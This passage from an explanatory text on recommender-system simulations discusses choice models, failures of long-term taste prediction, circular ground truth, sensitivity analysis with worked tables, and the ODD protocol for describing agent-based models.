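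The result for which model matched best is harder to interpret. The table shows six of the models with ItemKNN, a simple neighbour method. In the exponential models, a simulated user chooses the film in position $k$ with probability $e^{-\alpha k}$, and in the logarithmic ones with probability $\alpha/\log_2(k+1)$. The second column gives the expected number of films chosen per round if these probabilities apply separately to each of the ten films on the list.

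| Choice model | Films chosen per round | Rounds with a film the person really chose | Match with real genre mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, $\alpha$ = 1.4 | 0.33 | 1.6% | 0.871 |
| Exponential, $\alpha$ = 1.0 | 0.58 | 2.1% | 0.869 |
| Logarithmic, $\alpha$ = 0.2 | 0.91 | 2.2% | 0.864 |
| Exponential, $\alpha$ = 0.6 | 1.21 | 2.3% | 0.859 |
| Always the top two | 2.00 | 2.5% | 0.852 |
| Logarithmic, $\alpha$ = 0.75 | 3.41 | 3.4% | 0.842 |

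The more films a model's simulated users choose, the more exact matches the model gets and the worse its genre match becomes. The genre measure compares each person's whole history, including films from before the simulation, so a simulated user who chooses very few films keeps almost the same history, which still resembles the real user's later history fairly well. Under the model with the best genre match, a simulated user would choose about 8 films in two years, while the real users rated about 50. That model may therefore have matched genres best because its users chose so few films. Ungruh and colleagues acknowledge that the number of choices affects their measures.

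They then gave each person the choice model that had best matched that person with ItemKNN, and tested this mixture with the other recommenders. It raised the genre match only slightly, by at most 0.005 (from 0.873 to 0.878). They chose and scored each person's model on the same two years, so the gain might be smaller in a new period. The study still gives good reason to doubt that a single choice model suits everyone.

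### Six months of fitting, four years of prediction

The same team ran a harder test on music listening in *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025), using records from 1,262 people who were between 12 and 25 at the start. They trained the recommender on the first six months of records. From the next six months, they determined a setting for each person that controls whether the simulated person favours genres played often or genres played recently. They then simulated another four years and compared the simulated choices with the new artists people actually listened to.

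Among those who were 13 at the start, the genre match was 0.684 in the first four weeks, 0.578 after a year and 0.497 by age 17. This group had only 42 people, but the match declined at every age.

Real tastes changed more than simulated ones. Alternative artists fell from 17.1% of the new artists that real 13-year-olds tried to 12.9% by age 17, while in the simulation their share went from 21.1% to 21.6%. The simulation also did not reproduce a decline in exploration. Over a year, real 13-year-olds went from trying 13.9 new artists every four weeks to 7.8, but their simulated counterparts were still trying nearly 19.

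A simulation that predicts individuals badly could still rank two recommendation strategies correctly if its errors affect both equally, but they may not. A consumer-first strategy depends on knowing each person's tastes, so unexpected changes in those tastes would probably harm it more than a strategy that shows everyone the same popular items. Simulations with fixed tastes may therefore overstate the long-run advantage of personalised recommendations.

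### Circularity

A simulation is circular if the recommender under test, or a similar one, helped create the ground truth used to judge it. In the film-service model, for example, consumers' actual tastes are the provider's predictions plus some noise.

The data can also make a simulation circular. Dan, from the earlier example, likes action and humour equally, but an old recommender showed him only action films. A researcher uses matrix factorisation to fill in his missing ratings, treats the results as his true tastes, and compares two recommenders. One uses matrix factorisation and suggests another action film. The other is designed to try new kinds of film and suggests a farce.

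| Recommender | Film | Dan's rating in the simulation | Dan's real rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | Action film | 3 | 3 |
| Exploring | Farce | 0 | 4 |

The simulation picks the wrong winner because it contains the same mistake as the first recommender. Adding more simulated people with similar histories would not correct the mistake.

Choice models can have this problem too. Hazrati and Ricci trained theirs on clicks made under one shop's recommender and leave open whether the models would work with a different one. Customers who have learned to ignore poor recommendations might start clicking if the recommendations improved.

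Researchers can reduce circularity by generating tastes independently of any recommender or by using ratings of randomly selected items, which cover items that a recommender would not have suggested. If neither is possible, they can fill in the missing ratings with several methods and check whether the same recommender performs best each time.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis means changing the assumptions and checking whether the conclusion changes. In a simulation of recommendation strategies, the most useful things to vary include:

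- the horizon, or number of rounds
- the number of runs with different random draws
- whether consumers can leave, and how readily
- how fast trust falls after bad recommendations
- the choice model and the definition of each outcome.

The shop from the earlier worked example shows why researchers should vary some of these assumptions together. Relevance-first earns 1 per customer each period. Margin-first starts at 1.5, but its customers become less likely to buy as they lose trust. The table adds a case in which 1% of margin-first's remaining customers also leave for good each period.

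| Fall in purchase probability per period | Customers leaving per period | Margin-first total after 20 periods | Margin-first total after 52 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 27.31 | 61.06 |
| 1% | 1% | 24.95 | 48.87 |
| 3% | None | 22.81 | 39.74 |
| 3% | 1% | 20.98 | 33.19 |
| Relevance-first, for comparison | None | 20.00 | 52.00 |

Margin-first wins in every row after 20 periods, but after 52 it wins only if trust falls slowly and nobody leaves. Over 52 periods, adding departures changes the winner with a 1% fall in trust but not with a 3% fall, so a researcher who tested only the 3% fall might wrongly conclude that departures don't matter.

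A short time horizon can also lead to overestimates. In the simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, the growth in concentration gradually slowed, so extrapolating from the first few months would have predicted too much concentration.

### Why more runs don't correct a wrong assumption

The number of runs affects only chance. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of the average over $n$ runs is

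$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose real customers behave as in the second row of the table, so margin-first ends 3.13 behind after 52 periods. A researcher who leaves out departures simulates the first row instead, where margin-first ends 9.06 ahead. If $s$ is 10, the standard error is 2 with 25 runs and 0.2 with 2,500. The extra runs make the estimate of 9.06 more precise, but they don't correct the error caused by leaving out departures.

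The studies differ widely in how many runs they used. Several of those described earlier used only three or five runs per setting. Aridor and colleagues, in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019), simulated 100 populations of 100 users for each combination of parameters, though for only 20 periods. Winecoff and colleagues averaged over 400 trials and still got opposite results from two definitions of similarity.

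### What a simple model can show

An unrealistic model can still be informative, depending on its purpose. Winecoff and colleagues contrast two examples. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working physical model of San Francisco Bay to test a proposed dam. The model had to reproduce the bay's currents, so the engineers calibrated it with measurements taken there. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation resembles no real city, but it shows that a single preference about one's neighbours is enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods. Other causes may matter more in practice.

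Many recommender simulations are closer to Schelling's model. Yeung's, for example, shows that heavy reliance on recommendations can be enough to make them useless, but not how often this happens.

Simple consumers can also help isolate what a recommender does. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) argue that realistic users are at least as hard to build as good recommenders, and that deliberately artificial ones can be more revealing. They connected simulated users to a large working recommender with millions of items. Each user started with one random item, then repeatedly picked at random from a list of ten.

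The starting items had an average popularity at about the 50th percentile. The first recommendation raised this by 34 points, and after 50 steps it was at the 83rd percentile. Users who started with an obscure item ended at almost the same percentile as those who started with a popular one. Since these simulated users had no preferences, the increase must have come from the recommender. The simulation does not show how much the recommender affects real people, who do have preferences.

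Even this design's results depend on its assumptions. In a second test by Yao, Halpern and colleagues, on MovieLens data, the popularity of recommended films jumped at first and then declined over 150 steps. Holzleitner and colleagues found that popularity bias grew over time on the same kind of data. One likely reason for the difference is that Holzleitner and colleagues retrained the recommenders after every round. Yao, Halpern and colleagues kept the model's parameters fixed and never recommended the same film to the same user twice, so users gradually ran out of popular films.

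Simulations can also rank strategies under stated conditions and identify the data needed to choose between them. The shop's manager can learn from the sensitivity table even if the model of her customers is imperfect. If trust is falling by about 1% per period and she plans to stay open for a year, she should find out how many customers are leaving.

*Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) argues that simulation can isolate the effect of one feature, because simulated platforms can differ in only that feature. Real platforms differ in too many ways at once. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) recommends simulation for catching problems before launch, but warns that good simulated results are not a "carte blanche" for claims about real performance.

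### Describing and reading a simulation

A standard description makes assumptions easier to find. Ecologists led by Volker Grimm introduced one for agent-based models in 2006, called the ODD protocol, for "overview, design concepts and details". It has seven parts:

1. the model's purpose
2. its agents, their characteristics, and the scales of time and space
3. the processes and the order in which they run
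4. the design concepts, such as how agents learn, adapt and interact
5. the starting conditions
6. any outside data that drive the model as it runs
7. the full rules for each process.

For the film service, the second part would require the researchers to say how much real time a step represents, and the seventh would specify how consumers' expectations change as they run out of good films. ODD improves the description but doesn't test the assumptions, so readers still have to judge those for themselves. These questions can help:

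- Do the researchers want to show that something can happen, or to predict what a particular service will experience?
- Where do consumers' "true" tastes come from, and does that source favour one of the recommenders?
- Which parameters did the researchers estimate from data, and which did they choose?
- Does the model reproduce any real pattern that they did not use to build it?
- Is there a matching run without recommendations?
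- Does the same strategy win with another choice model, a longer horizon and consumers who can leave?
- Do the margins of error cover only chance, or also uncertainty about the assumptions?
- Could another team repeat the study from the published description and code?
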